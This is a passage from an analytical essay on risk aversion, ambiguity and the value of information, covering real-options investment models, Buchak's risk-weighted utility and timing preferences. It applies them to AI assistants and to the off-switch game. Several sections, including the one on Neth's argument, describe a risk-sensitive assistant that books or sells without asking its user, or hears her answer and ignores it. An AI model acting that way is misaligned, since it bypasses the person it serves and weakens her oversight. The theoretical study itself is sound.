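For the developer who sells, building now is the safe choice and waiting is a gamble, so risk aversion makes him act sooner. At α = 0.1 he won't wait even if waiting is free. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the theorem requires the options to stay the same and today's price won't be available in a year. For the developer who keeps the building, building now is the bigger gamble, so risk aversion at first makes her more willing to wait. The values in her column later fall for the same reason Rob's did. By α = 0.05 she would rather build nothing than build now.

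An AI assistant could be in either position. Suppose it manages a user's shares and is deciding whether to sell them immediately or check with her first. Selling is irreversible, but it is the safe option because it locks in a price, so a more risk-averse assistant is more likely to sell before she replies. In Rob's case, the safe option was to do nothing, so an agent too cautious to pay for an answer did nothing.

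### What the investment models found

Three papers published in 2007 study investors who face risks that they can't fully offset. In *Valuing the option to invest in an incomplete market*, Henderson (2007) considers an entrepreneur with CARA utility who receives a single payment when she invests, as when a small biotechnology company sells a drug technology. Greater risk aversion lowers the value of her option to invest and the threshold at which she invests, because investing locks in the payment while waiting leaves her exposed to further changes in its size.

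She can offset part of the risk by trading an asset whose price moves with the project's value. If ρ is the correlation between the two, K is the cost of investing and V is the project value at which she invests, then V satisfies

V − K = [1 / (α(1 − ρ²))] × ln[1 + α(1 − ρ²)V / β]

where β is smaller for projects that are expected to grow faster. Risk aversion appears only as α(1 − ρ²), so being able to hedge has the same effect on her timing as being less risk-averse, once β is held fixed. In one of Henderson's examples, the cost is 1, ρ is 0.75 and α is 10. The entrepreneur then invests when the project is worth 1.29. If she waited until 1.8, which would be right for someone who didn't mind the remaining risk, she would lose about half of the option's value. Putting other values of α into the formula, with β unchanged, gives a threshold of about 1.63 for α = 1 and 1.11 for α = 50.

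Some projects grow fast enough that an investor who doesn't mind the remaining risk would wait forever. Henderson finds that for some of these growth rates, an entrepreneur with any positive risk aversion α will invest once the project's value reaches a threshold, which rises without limit as α approaches zero. A little risk aversion can therefore turn an agent that always defers into one that eventually acts.

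Hugonnier and Morellec (2007), in *Corporate control and real investment in incomplete markets*, reach a similar result for company managers. A risk-averse manager invests too early and loses much of the value of waiting. His fear of being replaced limits how early he invests, because investing at the wrong time makes a challenge to his control of the company more likely.

Miao and Wang compare the two kinds of developer directly. When the investor receives a lump sum, the threshold is approximately

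I + μ/r + (1/μ − α) × σ²/2

where I is the cost, r is the interest rate, and μ and σ are the average growth and the volatility of the payoff. A larger α lowers the threshold, so the investor acts sooner. The formula also shows how risk aversion can reverse the standard result about volatility. If α is below 1/μ, a more volatile payoff makes the investor wait longer. If α is above 1/μ, it makes her invest earlier.

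When the payoff is a stream of income, such as rent, investing no longer gets rid of the risk. Risk aversion then lowers both the value of owning the project and the value of the option to invest in it. Miao and Wang find that, in a first approximation, these effects cancel out and risk aversion doesn't change the timing. In a more precise approximation, which agrees with their numerical solutions, risk aversion delays investment slightly, because an investor who has not yet committed can still choose when to take on the risk.

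The effect of risk aversion can depend as much on the details of the model as on the form of the payoff. In *Real options and risk aversion*, Hugonnier and Morellec (2012) conclude that risk aversion delays investment, the opposite of what they found for managers. Miao and Wang note that a 2005 paper by the pair, which also concludes that risk aversion delays investment, applies the utility function to the interest cost of the investment as well as to the payoff. In *Strategic Technology Adoption and Hedging under Incomplete Markets*, Leippold and Stromberg (2014) model two risk-averse competitors, each deciding when to adopt a technology. They find that risk the competitors can't diversify away may speed up or delay the decision, depending on how often the technology changes.

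These results are about mathematical models of investors, and none of them establishes a general law about cautious agents. They suggest that a designer should ask, before raising an assistant's α, whether acting now would leave the user more or less exposed to risk than waiting.

### Unknown probabilities

The investors so far knew the odds. An investor who doesn't know them may judge each option by the least favorable probabilities, as the ambiguity-averse agent did in the hotel example. Economists also call ambiguity Knightian uncertainty. *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) shows that more ambiguity makes an investment opportunity less valuable, whereas more ordinary risk makes it more valuable.

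The developer example shows both effects. If next year's price will be 150 or 70 instead of 140 or 80, the project is riskier, and the average profit from waiting rises from 20 to 25. At the original prices, the developer might know only that the chance of the higher price is between 35% and 65%. If he judges by the worst case, waiting is then worth 0.35 × 40 = 14.

Ambiguity can make an agent more willing to wait, even when it lowers the value of the opportunity, because it can also make acting now less attractive. For the developer who keeps the building, building now is worth only 1 in the worst case, so the most she would pay to wait rises from 10 to 13. The developer who sells can still count on a profit of 10 today, so the most he would pay to wait falls from 10 to 4. His case fits a standard result described by the economist Delaney, in which an ambiguity-averse investor who receives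 a fixed lump sum invests at a lower threshold than a risk-neutral one. Neither developer has a concave utility function in this calculation, and their willingness to wait has changed only because they don't know the odds.

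## Can a risk-averse agent refuse free information?

An agent that follows Lara Buchak's rule can refuse free information, because Good's theorem covers only agents that maximize expected utility. To test whether deferral is independent of risk attitude in the sense of being risk-invariant, the examples change only the agent's risk attitude, keep its beliefs and the value of each outcome fixed, and check whether it still looks at the information before it chooses. Figures not credited to a source are new calculations.

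### Buchak's rule

Under risk-weighted expected utility (REU), an agent lists an option's possible utilities from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ. It starts from u₁ and adds each improvement in turn, after multiplying it by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, describes the agent's risk attitude. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) uses r(p) = p² as its main example. An even chance of $10 or nothing is then worth 0.25 × $10 = $2.50, even to an agent that values every dollar equally. Campbell-Moore and Salow like the theory partly because r is separate from beliefs and utilities. A designer could therefore, in principle, change only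 r.

The agent applies r to the probability of getting at least a given amount, not to the probability of each outcome. An agent that squared each outcome's probability separately would value an even chance of $11 or $12 at 0.25 × 11 + 0.25 × 12 = $5.75. It would then prefer a sure $10, even though the gamble pays more either way. Under REU, the same gamble is worth $11.25. Wakker defends REU's way of weighting probabilities, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, in *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance*.

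### Two bookings without a look

Suppose Rob uses r(p) = p² and must choose between two hotels for Alice. The garden hotel is worth 1 to her if the street is quiet and 0 if there is building work outside. Rob puts the chance of quiet at 0.9. The chain hotel is worth 0.80 either way. Rob can read the local news for free before booking.

Without the news, the garden hotel is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so Rob books it. The news has a 10% chance of raising the probability of quiet to 0.99 and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0.89. At 0.89, the garden hotel is worth only 0.792, so Rob would switch to the chain hotel. Rob can foresee this. Reading the news would therefore give Alice 1 with probability 0.099, 0.80 with probability 0.9, and nothing with probability 0.001. The REU of this prospect is

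0.999² × 0.80 + 0.099² × 0.20 ≈ 0.800

This is less than 0.81, so Rob books the garden hotel without reading the news. It would even accept a loss of almost 0.01 to avoid reading it. If Rob plans to switch after bad news, Alice has only a 9.9% chance of getting 1, and squaring reduces that to about 1%. The chance of good news therefore adds almost nothing, so reading is worth barely more than the chain hotel.

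Now suppose the chain hotel is worth 0.82, so that Rob would book it if it had to choose at once. This time the news has a 90% chance of raising the probability of quiet to 0.91 and a 10% chance of lowering it to 0.81. After good news, the garden hotel is worth 0.828 and Rob would switch to it. Reading first is worth

0.919² × 0.82 + 0.819² × 0.18 ≈ 0.813

so Rob books the chain hotel and again doesn't look.

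| Value of the chain hotel | Choose now | Read the news first | What Rob does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.800 | Books the garden hotel without looking |
| 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.813 | Books the chain hotel without looking |

Refusing to look can therefore lead to either a gamble or the safe option. A risk-neutral Rob would not object to reading in either case. When the chain hotel is worth 0.80, Rob would book the garden hotel regardless of the news, so reading makes no difference. When the chain hotel is worth 0.82, reading first raises the average from 0.900 to 0.901.

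Varying only the exponent k in r(p) = pᵏ shows how the refusal depends on risk attitude. Suppose the chain hotel is worth 0.80 and the news is the same as before. Up to about k = 1.92, Rob is indifferent to the news. Between 1.92 and 2.12, it books the garden hotel without reading the news, and between 2.12 and about 22, it books the chain hotel without reading it. Above that, Rob is so cautious that even good news wouldn't change its choice, and it is indifferent again. Rob doesn't prefer reading the news to choosing at once at any value of k.

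### Why the agent distrusts its later choice

The independence axiom requires that an agent that prefers B to A also prefers "B with probability p, otherwise C" to "A with probability p, otherwise C". Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, shows that an agent that breaks this rule can prefer to choose without information. Suppose it prefers B to A but prefers the mixture containing A to the mixture containing B. A die roll determines whether it gets C or the option it chooses. If the agent hears the result before choosing, and the result isn't C, it will take B. Hearing the result first therefore gives it the mixture containing B, which it likes less, so it would rather choose without hearing the result.

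Rob is in this position when the chain hotel is worth 0.80. After bad news, Rob prefers the chain hotel to the garden hotel, but before hearing the news, it prefers to book the garden hotel whatever the news turns out to be.

Wakker assumes only that the agent foresees its later choice and can't fix a different one in advance, whether or not it approves of that choice. He sets aside other reasons for avoiding information, such as fear of bad news or the effort of taking it in, and says that a model should include these among the outcomes. He concedes that this may look circular, since it lets a defender of the independence axiom explain away any sensible refusal. He concludes that agents should obey the axiom.

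Campbell-Moore and Salow give an example based on Allais's choices, with a 100-ticket lottery. One option pays $1,000 whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2–11 and $1,000 on the rest. With r(p) = p², the options are worth $1,000 and $990.10 to the agent, so it takes the sure payment. But if the agent learns that its ticket is between 1 and 11, it switches to the risky option, which is then worth about $1,653. On any other ticket, the two options pay the same. Learning first therefore leads to the same payoffs as taking the risky option, so the agent would pay up to $9.90 to avoid learning.

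The example doesn't depend on the squaring. An agent with Allais's preferences takes the risky option if tickets 12–100 pay nothing under either option, and the safe option in the other version. But once it knows that its ticket is between 1 and 11, it faces the same choice in both versions. Whichever option it then prefers, it will have switched in one of the versions, and in that version it would rather not find out before choosing.

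### Misleading evidence

In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak argues that a risk-averse agent may refuse free information because the chance of helpful evidence may not make up for the risk of misleading evidence. As Campbell-Moore and Salow explain the idea, evidence misleads an agent if it justifies an action that turns out worse than what the agent would otherwise have done. Even accurate evidence can do this. Under expected utility, the possible benefit always outweighs the risk, but it may not for an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

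In the hotel example, this kind of refusal can help or hurt Alice. When the chain hotel is worth 0.80, there is about an 80% chance that the news will lead Rob to give up a room she would have enjoyed. Acting on it would leave her 0.081 worse off on average, so she is better off if Rob doesn't look. When the chain hotel is worth 0.82, acting on the news would leave her 0.081 better off on average, but Rob refuses it because of the 8.1% chance that she ends up with nothing.

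In *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, Kinney and Bright apply Buchak's model to people who avoid learning about their own social advantages. John, a white man, can buy a train ticket for $50 or borrow his roommate's pass and risk a $250 fine if a conductor examines it closely. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the checks are biased in favor of white passengers. If they are, he has a 90% chance of avoiding close scrutiny, and otherwise a 50% chance. Kinney and Bright calculate that if John maximizes expected value, he would pay up to $5 to find out whether the checks are biased. If he squares the probabilities instead, he would pay up to about $6.30 not to find out, and would buy a ticket.

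Giving an AI a separate goal of having accurate beliefs might not solve the problem, because even an AI that wanted only accurate beliefs might decline free information if it applied Buchak's rule to accuracy. Buchak suggested that avoiding evidence might be reasonable as a way of pursuing one's goals but still wrong as a way of pursuing the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow disagree. If it is reasonable to be risk-averse about money, they see no reason why an agent shouldn't be risk-averse about accuracy too, and they show that such an agent can be right to avoid evidence even from the standpoint of accuracy.

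### When the odds are unknown

Ambiguity aversion can also lead an agent to refuse free information. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) describes two urns with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

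Before the toss, the chance of black is exactly one half, however the marbles are divided, so the bet is worth 1. Once the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the possible chances of black range from 0 to 1, because that urn might contain anything from no black marbles to ten. Philosophers call this widening dilation. An agent that judges each option by its lowest expected value will then decline the bet and get 0. Because it foresees this, it would pay any amount below 1 to avoid being told which urn was selected.

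Bradley and Steele compare such an agent to a committee. One member is sure that all the black marbles are in one urn, and another is sure that they are in the other. Each would want to know which urn the bet is on if she could place the bet alone. But neither controls what the committee will do with the answer, and a committee that always follows its most pessimistic member will turn the bet down.

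They prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better under every probability the agent considers possible. An agent following this rule may be allowed to refuse free evidence, but they prove that it is never required to. A designer could therefore make the agent always accept free evidence by instructing it to look whenever the rule allows. Such an instruction would not help the agent that goes by its lowest expected value, because that agent strictly prefers not to look.

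### Does this undermine the off-switch result?

Neth uses these findings to argue against the claim that an AI in the off-switch game will always defer. Designers might reasonably build AI agents that pay special attention to the worst case, or that don't assign exact probabilities when they know too little. Such agents sometimes prefer not to learn. If Rob is one of them, it may have no incentive to ask Alice and may book without asking.

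Neth notes that whether Rob avoids free information depends on what Rob can do after hearing from Alice. If Alice's verdict takes effect automatically, Rob has no later choice to distrust. If Rob hears her answer and then decides for itself, it might foresee making a choice that it now disapproves of, and so could avoid the information.

A risk-averse agent can't refuse free information in the original game if Alice is perfectly informed. Rob learns from her answer which of its two options is better, so any agent that respects dominance will do what she said and has no reason to fear its later choice. Buchak's rule respects dominance because its risk function r is always increasing. In Neth's example with values evenly spread between −10 and 90, an agent that squares probabilities values booking at 23.3 and asking at 24.3.

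The same holds for the earlier examples if the information is complete. If Rob could learn for certain from the news whether there would be building work, reading it would be worth 0.962 when the chain hotel is worth 0.80. The agent with the urns would choose to learn the color of the marble, which would be worth 1.5 to it.

Adding an option can make a risk-averse agent refuse free information again. In the example where the expensive hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, suppose Rob could also book a second hotel worth a certain 18. If asked, Alice will say only whether she prefers the expensive hotel to nothing. If she says yes, a Rob that squares probabilities values the expensive hotel at 20 and books it, although it may be worth less than 18 to her. If she says no, Rob books the second hotel. Before asking, Rob values the prospect of asking at 17.4, which is less than 18, so it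 books the second hotel without asking her. A risk-neutral Rob would ask, because asking raises the average value from 18 to 25.2.

Alice's answer is completely reliable, but Rob needs more information to choose among three options. Neth's argument therefore applies to an assistant that has several courses of action and asks about only one of them, though it doesn't refute the original theorem for a perfectly informed human. The argument also applies when Alice may be mistaken, which raises separate questions about whether an AI should defer to her at all.

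### An agent that doubts its own reasoning

Even an agent that maximizes expected utility can refuse free information if it isn't certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalization, which means adopting the probabilities it previously assigned on the supposition that the evidence was true. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that a rational agent shouldn't be certain that it will update this way.

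In one of his examples, someone is about to toss a fair coin twice, and Ann can bet on the second toss. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, so she would rather not bet. She can see the first toss before deciding. If she reasons correctly, seeing it won't change her decision. But she thinks there is some chance ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, become 90% sure that the second toss will differ from the first, and bet accordingly. By her current probabilities, such a bet loses $0.50 on average. Looking therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars, so she is better off not looking.

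In another example, the information is useful. The coin may be biased, and after one head Ann should think that another has a probability of 2/3. She could then make a modest bet that wins or loses $1, with an average gain of about $0.33. But she might become overconfident and make a larger bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which loses $2 on average by her present lights. She should refuse to look if the chance of overconfidence is above 1/7, or about 14%. (Neth has her become 90% confident, at which point the two bets tie. The example works if she becomes 95% confident.)

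Ann's risk attitude changes this limit. With CARA utility and α = 0.05 per dollar, she refuses to look once the chance of overconfidence passes about 9%. At α = 0.2, she never refuses, because even when she is 95% confident she is too cautious to make the larger bet. A little risk aversion makes her less willing to look than a risk-neutral agent, but more of it makes her willing again. Her deferral is therefore not risk-invariant, but it is separately adjustable to some extent, because a designer could make an agent readier to look without changing α by making its reasoning more reliable and giving it good evidence of this.

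Neth thinks AI agents will have this problem too. Conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so real systems can at best approximate it. An advanced agent would also realize that it is a physical system that can malfunction. Any chance of failure, however small, makes it right to refuse free information in some situation. People seem to act on similar doubts, as when teachers grade papers without looking at the names.

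Even an agent that updates by conditionalization can have reason not to look. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* discusses a clock whose single hand points to one of four positions. A glance from a distance rules out only the opposite position. The agent can bet on whether the position is odd or even, winning $0.40 if right and losing $0.60 if wrong. If the hand is at 1, the agent sees that it is at 4, 1 or 2, concludes that it is probably even, and loses. The same happens at every position, so a risk-neutral agent that expects to bet this way shouldn't look.

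The original off-switch game largely avoids these problems. In Neth's model of faulty updating, an agent still becomes certain of whatever it has learned. If Rob learns that the booking would be bad for Alice, it won't book, even if it updates its other beliefs badly. If Rob might also misunderstand what a "no" means, a designer can make Alice's verdict take effect automatically.

### Keeping to a plan

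Agents that refuse information in these examples treat their later choices as outside their control, which philosophers call sophisticated choice. Bradley and Steele illustrate it with Odysseus, who knows that the Sirens' song would make him jump into the sea and has himself tied to the mast. A resolute agent instead picks the plan that looks best in advance and sticks to it, even if it later prefers something else.

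Ye proves that getting more evidence never makes an agent worse off, by its own prior standards, if the agent is certain to be resolute. Extra evidence makes more plans available, such as "bring an umbrella only if the forecast says rain", and adding plans can't make the best available plan worse. The argument covers most rules that break the independence axiom, including Buchak's, and it doesn't require the agent to be sure that it will update correctly.

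Philosophers disagree about whether resolute choice is rational. Critics object that it sometimes requires an agent to do what it no longer wants, while defenders reply that an agent should be consistent over time. A designer may not need to settle this, because software could carry out a stored plan without reconsidering it.

The greater difficulty is that a resolute agent may listen to an answer and then ignore it. When the chain hotel is worth 0.80, Rob's best plan is to book the garden hotel whatever the news is, so a resolute Rob has no objection to reading the news but won't act on it. In the example with the second hotel worth 18, Rob would let Alice answer and then book the second hotel even if she said yes. Campbell-Moore and Salow remark that resolute choice saves the value of evidence "somewhat trivially", and the criticism seems fair for a user who wants her answers to affect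 what the agent does.

### Building only expected-utility agents

A referee suggested to Neth that if risk-sensitive agents are dangerous, perhaps nobody should build them. Neth agrees that this is reasonable but replies that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want their AI agents to share these attitudes. An AI that couldn't share them would be less useful to those people.

That drawback may be smaller than it sounds. An agent that maximizes expected utility can still be as risk-averse as its user about any single gamble, if its designer chooses a suitable value of α. The assistant couldn't match a user with Allais's preferences in both of Allais's choices, or one who dislikes unknown odds as such. For most bookings and purchases, this drawback seems small compared with the benefit of an assistant that is willing to look at free information. The restriction wouldn't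 help an agent in Ann's position, though, because she already maximizes expected utility.

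## Can an agent's wish to know early be set apart from its risk attitude?

So far, information has mattered because of what the agent would do with it. An agent may also have a timing attitude, which means that it cares about when it learns something even if it can't act on it. The assistant that prefers the hotel waiting list with the earlier announcement has this attitude. A timing attitude could also make an agent ask a question sooner or put it off.

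Both senses of "independent" apply here. In the standard models, an agent's preference for learning outcomes early or late changes with its risk attitude, and can be adjusted separately only by accepting a tradeoff. Worked figures without a named source are new calculations.

### Caring when the news comes

The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus set out the usual framework in 1978. They described a prospect as a tree that records what the agent might get and when each uncertainty is resolved. *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) gives a simple example. A person's consumption is certain in periods 0 and 1. From period 2 on, it will be permanently high or permanently low, depending on a coin toss. Does she care whether the toss happens in period 1 or period 2? The example uses consumption rather than income so that she cannot use early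 knowledge to plan her spending better.

In Kreps and Porteus's framework, the agent works backward from the last period. Its value at each date is

U_t = W(c_t, E[U_{t+1}])

where c_t is current consumption, E[U_{t+1}] is the average of the possible values next period, and W is a rule for combining the two. If the toss takes place in period 1, the agent knows by then whether its future is good or bad. Seen from period 0, its value is the average of W(c, good) and W(c, bad). If the toss takes place in period 2, the agent applies W once, to the average of good and bad. By Jensen's inequality, the early toss is better if W curves upward in its second argument, and the late toss is better if W curves downward. If W is a straight line, the agent is indifferent. Ordinary discounted expected utility is the straight-line case.

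### Two settings for three attitudes

Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published the best-known version of this framework in 1989. Their agent first reduces its uncertain future to a certainty equivalent, M, and then combines M with current consumption:

M_t = (E[U_{t+1}^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

U_t = [(1−β) × c_t^(1−1/ψ) + β × M_t^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

Here β is the discount factor, and γ is the agent's relative risk aversion. It differs from the α of the CARA formula in that doubling both outcomes of a gamble doubles its certainty equivalent. At γ = 5, an even chance of 100 or 50 is worth about 59, compared with 75 for a risk-neutral agent. The parameter ψ measures willingness to shift consumption over time. If the return on saving rises by 1%, the agent raises next year's consumption relative to this year's by about ψ%. An agent with a low ψ wants about the same amount every year. (If γ or ψ equals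 1, logarithms replace the powers.)

In ordinary discounted expected utility with power functions, an agent's aversion to risk (γ) always equals its aversion to uneven consumption over time (1/ψ). Epstein and Zin's version lets the two differ, but their values also determine when the agent prefers to get news. It prefers early news if γ is greater than 1/ψ, late news if γ is less, and is indifferent if they are equal.

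Suppose an assistant manages the budget of a user who will spend 100 this year and either 150 or 50 next year, depending on a coin toss. She can't move money between the years. The assistant has γ = 5 and weights the two years equally (β = 0.5). The toss takes place either before this year begins or just before next year. The table gives the constant yearly spending that the assistant values as much as each prospect:

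| ψ | 1/ψ | Early toss | Late toss | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 83.4 | 77.9 | Early |
| 0.2 | 5 | 68.5 | 68.5 | None |
| 0.1 | 10 | 63.2 | 64.0 | Late |

With an early toss, the assistant combines this year with each possible next year before it applies its risk aversion. At ψ = 1.5, a good year makes up for much of a bad one, so the combined values are 123 and 72, a milder gamble than 150 or 50. At ψ = 0.1, the worse year largely determines the combined value, so the values are 108 and 54, and the assistant would rather not face that gamble now.

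Epstein and colleagues measure the strength of such preferences by the timing premium. This is the largest share of its consumption, now and in every later period, that an agent would give up to have all its uncertainty end next month. A negative premium means that it would pay to keep the news late. For an agent whose consumption grows at a random rate each month, independently of earlier months and roughly as US consumption does, they report these premiums among others:

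| γ | ψ = 1.5 | ψ = 0.2 | ψ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 0.0% | −0.8% |
| 2 | 1.2% | −0.9% | −1.1% |

Each column holds ψ fixed and changes only risk aversion. At ψ = 0.2, raising γ from 2 to 10 turns a preference for late news into a preference for early news, so the timing attitude depends on risk aversion. Within a row, where γ is fixed, a designer can change the timing attitude without changing the risk attitude, but only by changing ψ, and so how the agent trades this year against next. To keep the agent indifferent to timing when γ goes from 5 to 10, she has to halve ψ as well.

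### Risk aversion at every step

An agent can also have a timing attitude when its designer never thought about timing. Suppose an agent adds its current payoff to 0.9 times the certainty equivalent of its value next period, which it calculates using the CARA formula with α = 0.02. It will receive either 0 or 100, with equal probability, two periods from now.

If the agent learns the result only when the payoff arrives, it applies the formula to a gamble between 0 and 100. The certainty equivalent is 28.3, which is worth 22.9 today after discounting twice. If the agent learns one period earlier, the payoff is still a period away, so good news is worth only 90. The certainty equivalent of a gamble between 0 and 90 is 27.0, which is worth 24.3 today after discounting once. The agent would therefore pay up to 1.4 today to learn early, although it can't act on the news.

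| α | Learns one period early | Learns at the payoff | Most it would pay today to learn early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 0.6 |

If the designer changes only α, this agent's timing attitude is not risk-invariant. It also depends on discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent with α = 0.02 would give up only about 0.16 to know early, and with no discounting it would give up nothing. The effect is negligible for an assistant that waits a few hours for a reply about a hotel, but it could matter for an agent that plans over years.

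Designers of sequential decision-makers build agents in this step-by-step way. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) studies agents that combine a rule for risk with a rule for time at each step of a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing environment. He shows when a designer can separate what such an agent remembers for its beliefs from what it remembers for its tastes, but the agent's attitude to timing still follows from its rules for risk and time together.

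A designer could instead apply risk aversion only once, to the discounted total. Discounting 0 or 100 over two periods gives 0 or 81, and the certainty equivalent at α = 0.02 is 25.6 no matter when the agent learns the result. The agent is indifferent to timing at every α, so its timing attitude is risk-invariant. But if it keeps discounting everything to the original start date, the stakes of later gambles shrink and it becomes less cautious about them. After seven periods, it treats a gamble for immediate payoffs as if α were below 0.01. Resetting the start date each period would keep α constant, but the agent would abandon some of its earlier plans.

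### What the theorems rule out

Three theorems show how far this problem extends beyond particular formulas. Strzalecki's *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion* (2013) proves one and reports the other two.

Chew and Epstein showed in 1989 that, when an agent knows the probabilities, expected utility is the only way of evaluating risk that guarantees it is indifferent to when it learns the outcome. Such an agent therefore can't have Allais's preferences if it evaluates its prospects period by period. Grant, Kajii and Polak showed in 2000 that even an agent that never minds learning early must use expected utility, within a large class of rules that includes those that weight probabilities as Buchak's does.

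A variation on the waiting list shows the problem. Suppose Alice gets a room worth 100 if at least one of two other guests cancels. Each guest has an even chance of canceling, and Rob squares probabilities, as in the earlier examples of Buchak's rule. The example ignores discounting.

| When Rob hears | Value to Rob |
|---|---|
| Both answers tonight | 56.25 |
| One tonight, one on Friday | 43.75 |
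| Both on Friday | 56.25 |

The chance of at least one cancellation is 0.75, so Rob values hearing both answers together, whether tonight or on Friday, at 0.75² × 100 = 56.25. If Rob hears only one answer tonight, that guest may cancel, which makes the room certain and worth 100. Otherwise the chance of a room falls to one half, and the prospect is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25. Rob values this gamble between 100 and 25 at 25 + 0.5² × 75 = 43.75. Rob would therefore rather hear both answers on Friday than one tonight, but if one is due tonight, Rob would like the other tonight too. So Rob has no general preference for early or late news. A risk-neutral agent would value all three arrangements at 75.

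Strzalecki studies agents that have to form their own view of the odds, discount in the usual way, and dislike payoffs that vary with the state of the world. He proves that among these agents, only those that follow maxmin expected utility are indifferent to when they learn the outcome. The ambiguity-averse agents in the earlier examples follow this rule, judging each option by its lowest expected value across the probability distributions they consider. Expected utility is the special case in which the agent considers only one distribution.

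The proof turns on a simple test. Let I be the agent's certainty equivalent, ξ an uncertain payoff, β the discount factor and k a sure payoff. The agent is indifferent to timing if and only if

I(βξ + k) = βI(ξ) + k

for every ξ and k. It prefers early news if the left side is always at least as large. So shrinking the stakes has to shrink the certainty equivalent in proportion, and adding a sure amount has to raise it by that amount. The CARA agent passes the second part but fails the first, because it minds small gambles proportionally less than large ones. A maxmin agent passes both, because the same distribution is the worst one whether a payoff is near or far away.

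For example, suppose a maxmin agent puts the chance of winning the 100 somewhere between 35% and 65%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prospect is worth 28.35 to it whether it learns early or late. If the range widens to 20–80%, the value drops to 16.2, again with either timing. A designer can therefore make such an agent more or less averse to ambiguity without making it care when it learns. The other common models of ambiguity aversion don't allow this. Those that Strzalecki calls variational, which include the step-by-step CARA agent, always favor learning early.

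Strzalecki notes that an agent with a rule like Rob's can count as a maxmin agent in his setting. This is consistent with the earlier theorems because they also cover news that arrives in parts, while Strzalecki's definition only moves a whole bet from one date to another. Rob is indifferent between hearing both answers tonight and hearing both on Friday. A designer who wants Rob to be neutral about timing therefore has to ask whether the news will come all at once.

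Strzalecki shows that the choices of some agents, including the CARA one, fit two descriptions equally well. One attributes the agent's timing attitude to how it treats uncertainty, and the other to how it combines the present with the future. A designer therefore can't tell from those choices which part of the agent to change.

### The price of separation

Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, list three properties that economists would like an agent to have: it keeps to its plans as events unfold, its attitudes to time and risk are separate, and it can be indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved. They note that the standard models can't provide all three across every kind of choice. Epstein and Zin's model lacks timing indifference whenever γ differs from 1/ψ.

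An older model, by Selden and Stux (1978), gives up consistent planning instead. Its agent, judging from today, replaces each future period's uncertain consumption with a certainty equivalent and values the sequence as if it were certain. These certainty equivalents don't depend on when the news arrives, so the agent is always indifferent to timing. A designer can freely change the agent's risk attitude without changing this indifference.

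The agent can make a plan that it later breaks. Suppose it doesn't discount, uses α = 0.02, and expects a coin toss next year. If the coin lands heads, the user will get 100 the year after, and the agent can add either 10 next year or 12 the year after. Today, the extra 10 amounts to an even chance of 10 or nothing, which is worth 4.8. The extra 12 turns an even chance of 100 into an even chance of 112, which raises its value by only 1.3. The agent therefore plans to take the 10. Once the coin has landed heads, no risk remains and 12 is more than 10, so the agent takes the 12 instead.

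Kubler and colleagues find conditions under which such an agent keeps to its plans when it saves and invests. With the usual power functions, the certainty-equivalent return on its best portfolio must not depend on what has happened so far. The agent then consumes and invests exactly as an Epstein–Zin agent with the same γ and ψ would. Only the Epstein–Zin agent would pay to know early, so an observer can't tell from their investments which one has a timing attitude. When the conditions fail, the loss can be small. In an example with γ = 10 and realistic returns, they estimate it at about 1% when ψ is between 0.5 and 0.75 and about 4% when ψ is 1.5.

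Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, partly separates risk aversion from the wish to know early by giving the risk part of Epstein and Zin's model a more flexible function. He also describes correlation aversion, which is easy to confuse with a timing attitude. In one gamble, a single coin toss at the start fixes consumption at 1 or 0 in all later periods, while in another, each period's consumption depends on a new toss. The single toss gives the news earlier, but separate tosses let good periods offset bad ones. An agent that likes early news may still choose the separate tosses, so its choice is a poor measure of its timing attitude.

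### Do people pay to know early?

Epstein and colleagues applied their thought experiment to a leading model of stock prices, in which changes in economic growth last a long time. With γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, the model's typical investor would give up 31% of her consumption for life to have all uncertainty about it end next month. With γ = 7.5, she would give up 24%. They find these figures implausible, since she can't use the information. They argue that anxiety can't justify giving up so much in this model, because an anxious person's willingness to bear a given risk would change as the date of the news approached, and the model doesn't allow such changes.

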